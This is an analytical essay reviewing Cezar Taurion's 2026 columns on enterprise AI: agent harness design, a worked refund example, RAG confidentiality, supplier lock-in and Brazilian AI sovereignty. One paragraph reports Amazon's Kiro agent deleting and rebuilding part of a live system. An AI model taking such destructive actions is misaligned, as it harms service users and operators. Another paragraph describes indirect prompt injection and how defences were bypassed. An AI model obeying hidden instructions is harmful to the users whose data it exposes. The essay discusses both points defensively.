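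So the example supports Taurion on timing and his opponent on reorganisation. InfoMoney's *O erro que impede empresas de extrair valor real da inteligência artificial* (2026) describes an INSEAD and Harvard study with a similar result for AI, in which large gains appear when companies transform entire workflows instead of isolated tasks. Taurion's view allows for this. In iMasters, he distinguishes a company's formal structure from the way it works day to day, and says many firms are already changing their daily work a great deal. His disagreement with the article is therefore mainly about formal structure.

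He adds that there is no robust evidence yet of transformational productivity gains across the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows how large gains in particular tasks can almost vanish at that scale. To a first approximation:

gain in the economy's productivity = share of work affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would affect 4.6% of work and cut the cost of that work by 14.4% on average, an overall saving of about 0.7%. He took those inputs from early studies of much weaker systems. If AI affected 20% of work and cut its cost by 30%, the same formula would give 6%. The weak evidence of an effect in national statistics in mid-2026 is compatible with either outcome. It is a fair objection to claims that the revolution has already happened, but it is of little use for predicting the next five years.

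### Entry-level jobs

The title of Taurion's 16 June column says that AI is transforming work rather than eliminating professions. Three days later, in iMasters, he was more worried. If companies automate entry-level tasks, he asks, where will future experts get the experience they need to supervise AI? He compares this to removing the bottom rungs of a ladder and then wondering why so few qualified people are at the top.

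The two positions are compatible, because a profession can survive while hiring far fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such fall. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a shock that hit a whole firm equally can't explain the difference. This is the best support for Taurion's ladder, though it doesn't show that AI was doing the work beginners would have done. Employers may have stopped hiring them because they expected AI to do that work, much as his colleague's recruiters demand AI skills because they believe the hype.

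Taurion doesn't say who should pay to keep entry-level jobs. A company that trains beginners pays for the training, but a competitor can hire them away once they are good at checking AI's work. Each company therefore saves money by leaving the training to others, even if all of them can see a shortage of skilled workers coming.

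## His advice to companies: reliable systems and dependence on suppliers

Much of Taurion's practical advice is about how companies that can't check everything their AI produces can build systems that limit the damage from its mistakes. In his iMasters column of 15 July 2026, he argues that a growing number of business uses are limited less by the model than by the engineering needed to use it reliably. He says that differences between models in capability, cost and speed still matter in many applications.

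### Why demonstrations succeed and production fails

Taurion points out that a demonstration normally uses known data and predictable scenarios. In production, documents change, suppliers replace models, users ask for unexpected things and outside systems go down.

Demonstrations are also short. An agent that handles 95% of requests correctly has a 77% chance of handling five in a row without an error (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). At 1,000 requests a day, the same agent makes about 50 errors, even if the real requests are no harder than those in the demonstration.

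His diagnosis is common in the industry. Labate (2026), in *Empresas falham ao ampliar projetos de IA por falta de estratégia*, reports on a panel of executives from OpenAI, Salesforce, Amgen and Thomson Reuters. They said pilots often perform well but companies then fail to expand them, mostly for lack of planning, governance and clear goals. OpenAI and Salesforce sell AI, so it suits them to blame their customers' planning. Lima (2026), in *40% dos projetos de IA agêntica serão cancelados*, discusses a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls.

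LangChain, an American company that makes software for building agents, ran a more direct test in early 2026. It kept the same model in its coding agent and changed only the software around it. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. Engineering can make a large difference, but newer models have also raised scores on such tests, so the result doesn't show whether engineering or the model matters more.

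### One refund request, five layers

Taurion calls the software around the model a production agent harness. It gives an agent its context, limits its permissions and records what it does. He admits that the term isn't well established, and it may never become so. Five days later, iMasters published *Além do Harness* (2026), in which the data engineer Airton Lira Junior already looks beyond the harness to "loop engineering".

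An invented refund request shows what Taurion's five layers are for. Ana bought a R$400 blender online and received it five days ago. She writes to the shop that it is too loud and she wants her money back.

The inference layer sits between the shop's software and the model, so the shop can change supplier without rebuilding the system. If the usual supplier's service is down when Ana writes, the layer sends her message to another model. This is safe only if the shop has tested the second model, for instance on a few hundred old requests. The layer also adds a security risk. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool for switching between models. These versions stole passwords and access keys from the machines they were installed on.

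Next comes the runtime, which coordinates the model, the tools and the order of the steps. Taurion's best advice is here. He says that where a database query, a business rule or an API can produce the result faster, more cheaply and more predictably, a well-designed system tends to use that instead of the model. Ana's message needs a model, because customers can ask for a refund in thousands of ways. The decision doesn't. Brazilian consumer law lets people who buy online change their minds within seven days of receiving the product, so the shop can use an ordinary rule:

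refund if days since delivery ≤ 7 and the order has not already been refunded

A model with this rule in its instructions would probably apply it correctly almost every time, but code applies it every time, at practically no cost, even when a customer pleads on day eight. The runtime also has to prevent double payments. If the payment system sends Ana R$400 but the confirmation gets lost, a badly designed agent will try again and she will get R$800. Attaching a unique number to each refund lets the payment system ignore the repeat.

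The monitoring and governance layer catches problems that produce no error message. Taurion notes that an agent can get worse without anyone touching its code, because the supplier updates the model or the documents change. Suppose an update raises the share of refund requests that the agent mistakes for exchanges from 1% to 6%. Ana gets a second loud blender instead of a refund, and every part of the system reports success. A person who checks 200 refund requests a week would easily notice the mistakes rising from about 2 to about 12.

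Taurion also wants each agent to have its own identity, with defined permissions and an audit trail. The shop might let this agent refund up to R$500, and only to the card used for the purchase. If a thief posing as Ana tricks the agent into attempting a refund to another card, the payment system will block it.

He thinks the context layer may be the most complex, because a company's knowledge is scattered across documents, databases, emails and old systems. In Ana's case, this layer has to find the right order and the current refund policy. If the delivery date is missing, it should pass the case to a person instead of letting the model guess.

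The layers don't run in this sequence. The software uses identity and context near the start, because it has to establish who Ana is and fetch her order before it can apply the rule.

### Two cases from practice

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December 2025. The mistake interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. Amazon sells the agent and so has an interest in blaming the user, but its explanation supports Taurion's advice on permissions, since the agent could take down the service only because it had the access to do so.

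The Brazilian grocery-delivery company Daki had more success, according to an account by its director of AI and data, Marcus Bernardi, that Gartner published. In December 2025 Daki was training "AI champions" in every department to use automation tools and a single model. It had delivered nine projects and had four more under way, yet it abandoned the plan within 60 days. Bernardi explains that open protocols for connecting models had become established and the main suppliers' models had become about equally good. Daki instead connected models directly to its data and built a curated semantic layer, which defines what the data mean (for example, whether "sales" includes cancelled orders). Adoption rose from zero to 82% of active users in eight weeks.

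Daki's change of plan fits Taurion's advice about replaceable models and good context. But the figure measures use, not profit, and it comes from the person in charge of the project. Answering questions about company data is also less dangerous than paying refunds, so the case provides little evidence about permissions.

Not every agent needs all five layers. iMasters' *Hermes* (2026) describes an open-source agent that the company Métricas Boss runs in the workplace chat program Slack for about ten dollars a month. It transcribes meetings and creates the resulting tasks by itself. Taurion says that more autonomous agents need more controls, but how much harm an agent's mistakes can do is a better guide. Hermes can do little harm even though it acts on its own, because if it creates a silly task, someone deletes it.

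Starting with agents like this would suit the gradual approach he recommended to executives in his iMasters column of 26 June. He warned that deep reorganisation carries operational risk, requires retraining and has uncertain benefits. He also wrote that AI is already close to basic infrastructure in software, digital marketing and customer service, while regulated healthcare, heavy industry and government lag behind.

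### Keeping secrets from the wrong people

A harness can also fail by giving a correct answer to someone who shouldn't have it. In iMasters' *LLMs não entendem confidencialidade. Sua arquitetura precisa entender* (2026), Taurion calls this one of the most underestimated risks of using LLMs in production. He says models have no built-in access control. They process public documents, confidential records, the company's instructions and the user's message all as tokens in one context window, the text a model can take into account at once.

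His example is a support assistant connected to a company's customer tickets. Someone asks it for cases similar to a login error, and the search brings back other customers' email addresses. The arithmetic of a typical RAG system makes this easy to understand. The software represents the question as a list of numbers, q, and each document as another list, d. It then fetches the documents with the highest similarity:

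similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top half of the formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom half corrects for the lists' overall size. The formula doesn't account for who may read a document or whether it is still valid. If the shop's 2024 refund policy scores 0.91 for Ana's question and the 2026 policy scores 0.89, the agent gets the old one. The software should therefore discard everything out of date or off limits to this user before it ranks the rest. Taurion recommends checking authorisation at the retrieval stage, and he warns that logs kept for debugging can also leak personal data and access keys.

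The title of his 9 June column in iMasters refers to "the hidden problem" of RAG projects. By July he was describing at least two problems, retrieval that ignores permissions and retrieval that doesn't detect when it has found too little information. *Sufficient Context* (2024), by Hailey Joren and colleagues, measured the effect of the second. Google's small open model Gemma answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no documents, when it mostly declined to answer, and 66% with documents that didn't contain enough information. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason to check that the documents are sufficient before the model writes an answer.

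For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised emails labelled confidential, even where customers had set rules to exclude them. Microsoft traced the problem to a coding error affecting the sent and draft folders, and said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. This is the kind of failure Taurion describes, because the model only summarised what the surrounding software gave it.

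Taurion is too optimistic about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. He recommends rigorously separating instructions from data. Developers try to do this, but nobody has made it reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Taurion's other recommendation, to give agents as few privileges as possible, is more dependable, because an attacker can't trick an agent into emailing the customer list to a stranger if the agent can't send email.

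### Lock-in

Lock-in is dependence on a supplier that makes switching to another costly. In his iMasters column of 21 July, Taurion says companies create it when they embed business rules in prompts written for one model or in features that only one supplier offers. He considers this a new form of technical debt and wants companies to treat the LLM as a replaceable component.

The cost of switching models is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company has 40 agents and a rival model would save it R$10,000 a month. If rewriting and retesting each agent costs R$5,000, the switch costs R$200,000 and takes 20 months to pay for itself. By then the rival model will probably be obsolete. If the rules are in ordinary code and the tests are ready, each agent might cost R$1,000 to move, and the switch would pay for itself in four months.

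Taurion also expects trouble when every department builds its own agents, with incompatible memories and login systems. He says that complexity then grows faster than the number of agents. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs will never interact, but even a small fraction of 4,950 connections is a lot to maintain. He recommends a common platform with shared identity, memory and access to models, plus continuous monitoring and regular revision of prompts and documents. This is sensible for a company with 100 agents, although a platform bought from one supplier can also create lock-in.

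On 25 June he published a column whose title links "cognitive lock-in" to Claude Tag, an agent that Anthropic had launched two days earlier. iMasters' *Slack ganha agente de IA que age no seu lugar* (2026) explains that Claude Tag continuously monitors Slack channels and acts for users according to rules they write. By the logic of the 21 July column, each rule makes leaving a little harder. Hermes does not depend on Anthropic's product, but it also works inside a chat service that someone else owns.

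### Two warnings from the United States

Taurion applied the same worry to whole countries in *Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia e vira infraestrutura estratégica*, published by iMasters on 22 June 2026. He was reacting to two developments. Anthropic had released models with restrictions that, he says, went beyond hacking and biotechnology and limited some research on potentially competing systems. The US government had also moved towards treating advanced AI as a national-security technology, subject to controls on access and exports. He names no model, law or document for either.

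The timing suggests he had Claude Fable 5 in mind. Anthropic launched it on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This fits his remark about debates over whether the model behaved differently depending on the user or context. Anthropic's commercial terms already barred customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models without its approval. If the new safeguards did cover such research, the change was in enforcement, because software can apply a limit to every request without anyone having to notice a breach.

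Anthropic had shown a supplier's power more clearly in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, wherever those companies operate. That rule would cover a Chinese manufacturer's subsidiary in Brazil.

American export policy has been less consistent than Taurion suggests. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and, for the first time, controlled exports of the most powerful closed models. It largely exempted 18 allies, but not Brazil. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule. In July the president ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI.

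This history supports Taurion's narrower claim that decisions made abroad can change the rules quickly, but it doesn't show a steady trend towards restriction, at least up to 2025. The policy went from export caps to export promotion in six months, which gives a Brazilian company planning a five-year investment good reason to worry.

### Chips, energy, data and skills

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to secure continued access to AI models and to the chips, energy, data and skills behind them. Taurion's main point is that access to models is not enough. A country can download a model for free and still need electricity and foreign chips to run it, data to adapt it, and engineers who can do this work.

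Of these, Brazil is strong in energy, with nearly 90% of its electricity coming from renewable sources, but very weak in chips. The state chipmaker Ceitec made simple chips, for uses such as tagging cattle, until one government ordered its liquidation. The next government reversed that decision.

Energy is one reason investors want to build data centres in Brazil. *A corrida do Brasil por poder computacional* (2026), by CGI.br, the committee that coordinates Brazil's internet, raises the possibility that this investment will make the country a global hub for training AI. But a data centre in Brazil isn't necessarily under Brazilian control. Its owner may reserve the capacity for foreign customers, and under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

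In *A corrida da IA mudou de fase*, published by iMasters on 1 July 2026, Taurion asks who decides which countries may use the most capable models, and who supervises those decisions. He finds the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project revealing because it implies that a strategic technology need not be equally available to everyone, though he doesn't think AI is equivalent to a nuclear weapon. He advises Brazil not to compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He defines sovereignty as reducing critical dependencies rather than doing everything alone, but he doesn't say which dependencies are critical.

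### Can Brazil carry out its plan?

In the 22 June column, Taurion judges that Brazil has a strategy but has yet to show that it can execute it. The strategy began with the EBIA, a set of guidelines from 2021 that critics faulted for lacking budgets and deadlines. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which the government presented in July 2024, has both.

His figure of R$23 billion is correct; the plan provides for R$23.03 billion between 2024 and 2028. More than half of that, about R$13.8 billion, is for innovation in companies, much of it as loans. Infrastructure and AI development get about R$5.8 billion, and training and education about R$1.2 billion. The total is a little over US$4 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about twenty times as much on capital investments in 2025 alone, so Taurion is right to advise against trying to match the leading laboratories.

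One of the government's goals in the plan was to have a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. In the TOP500 ranking of November 2025, three of the top five belonged to US government laboratories, one was in Germany and one belonged to Microsoft. The plan still had three years to run, so the government had not yet missed the goal, but it was very far from reaching it. Taurion's doubts about execution are reasonable, though he cites no spending figures or missed deadlines.

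### Open models and second suppliers

Companies can reduce their dependence without waiting for the government. One way is to use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. A supplier can't withdraw a copy that a company already has, but it can stop publishing new models. The best open-weight models come from China, so a Brazilian company that adopts them may just be depending on a different country.

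Running such a model can also be expensive. Suppose a suitable server rents for US$20 an hour, or US$14,400 for a 30-day month, while a commercial model costs US$2 per million tokens. If each refund request takes 20,000 tokens, 1,000 requests a day would use 600 million tokens a month and cost US$1,200. The company would pay twelve times as much for its own server, not counting the staff to maintain it. For most companies it makes more sense to buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting firm and keep the option of moving the same model to another host.

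Using several suppliers protects well against outages. If each of two services is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the company loses both for about four minutes a month, compared with about seven hours for one service alone. But it has to test every important change on two models and manage two contracts, and it may lose volume discounts. The calculation doesn't hold for political risks, because two American suppliers are subject to the same export rules and one decision in Washington could cut off both.

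A company worried about that could keep an open-weight model as a fallback, even if it is some months behind the best. The lag would hardly matter for Ana's refund, because the model only has to recognize that she wants her money back. It would matter much more to a bank that relies on AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do.
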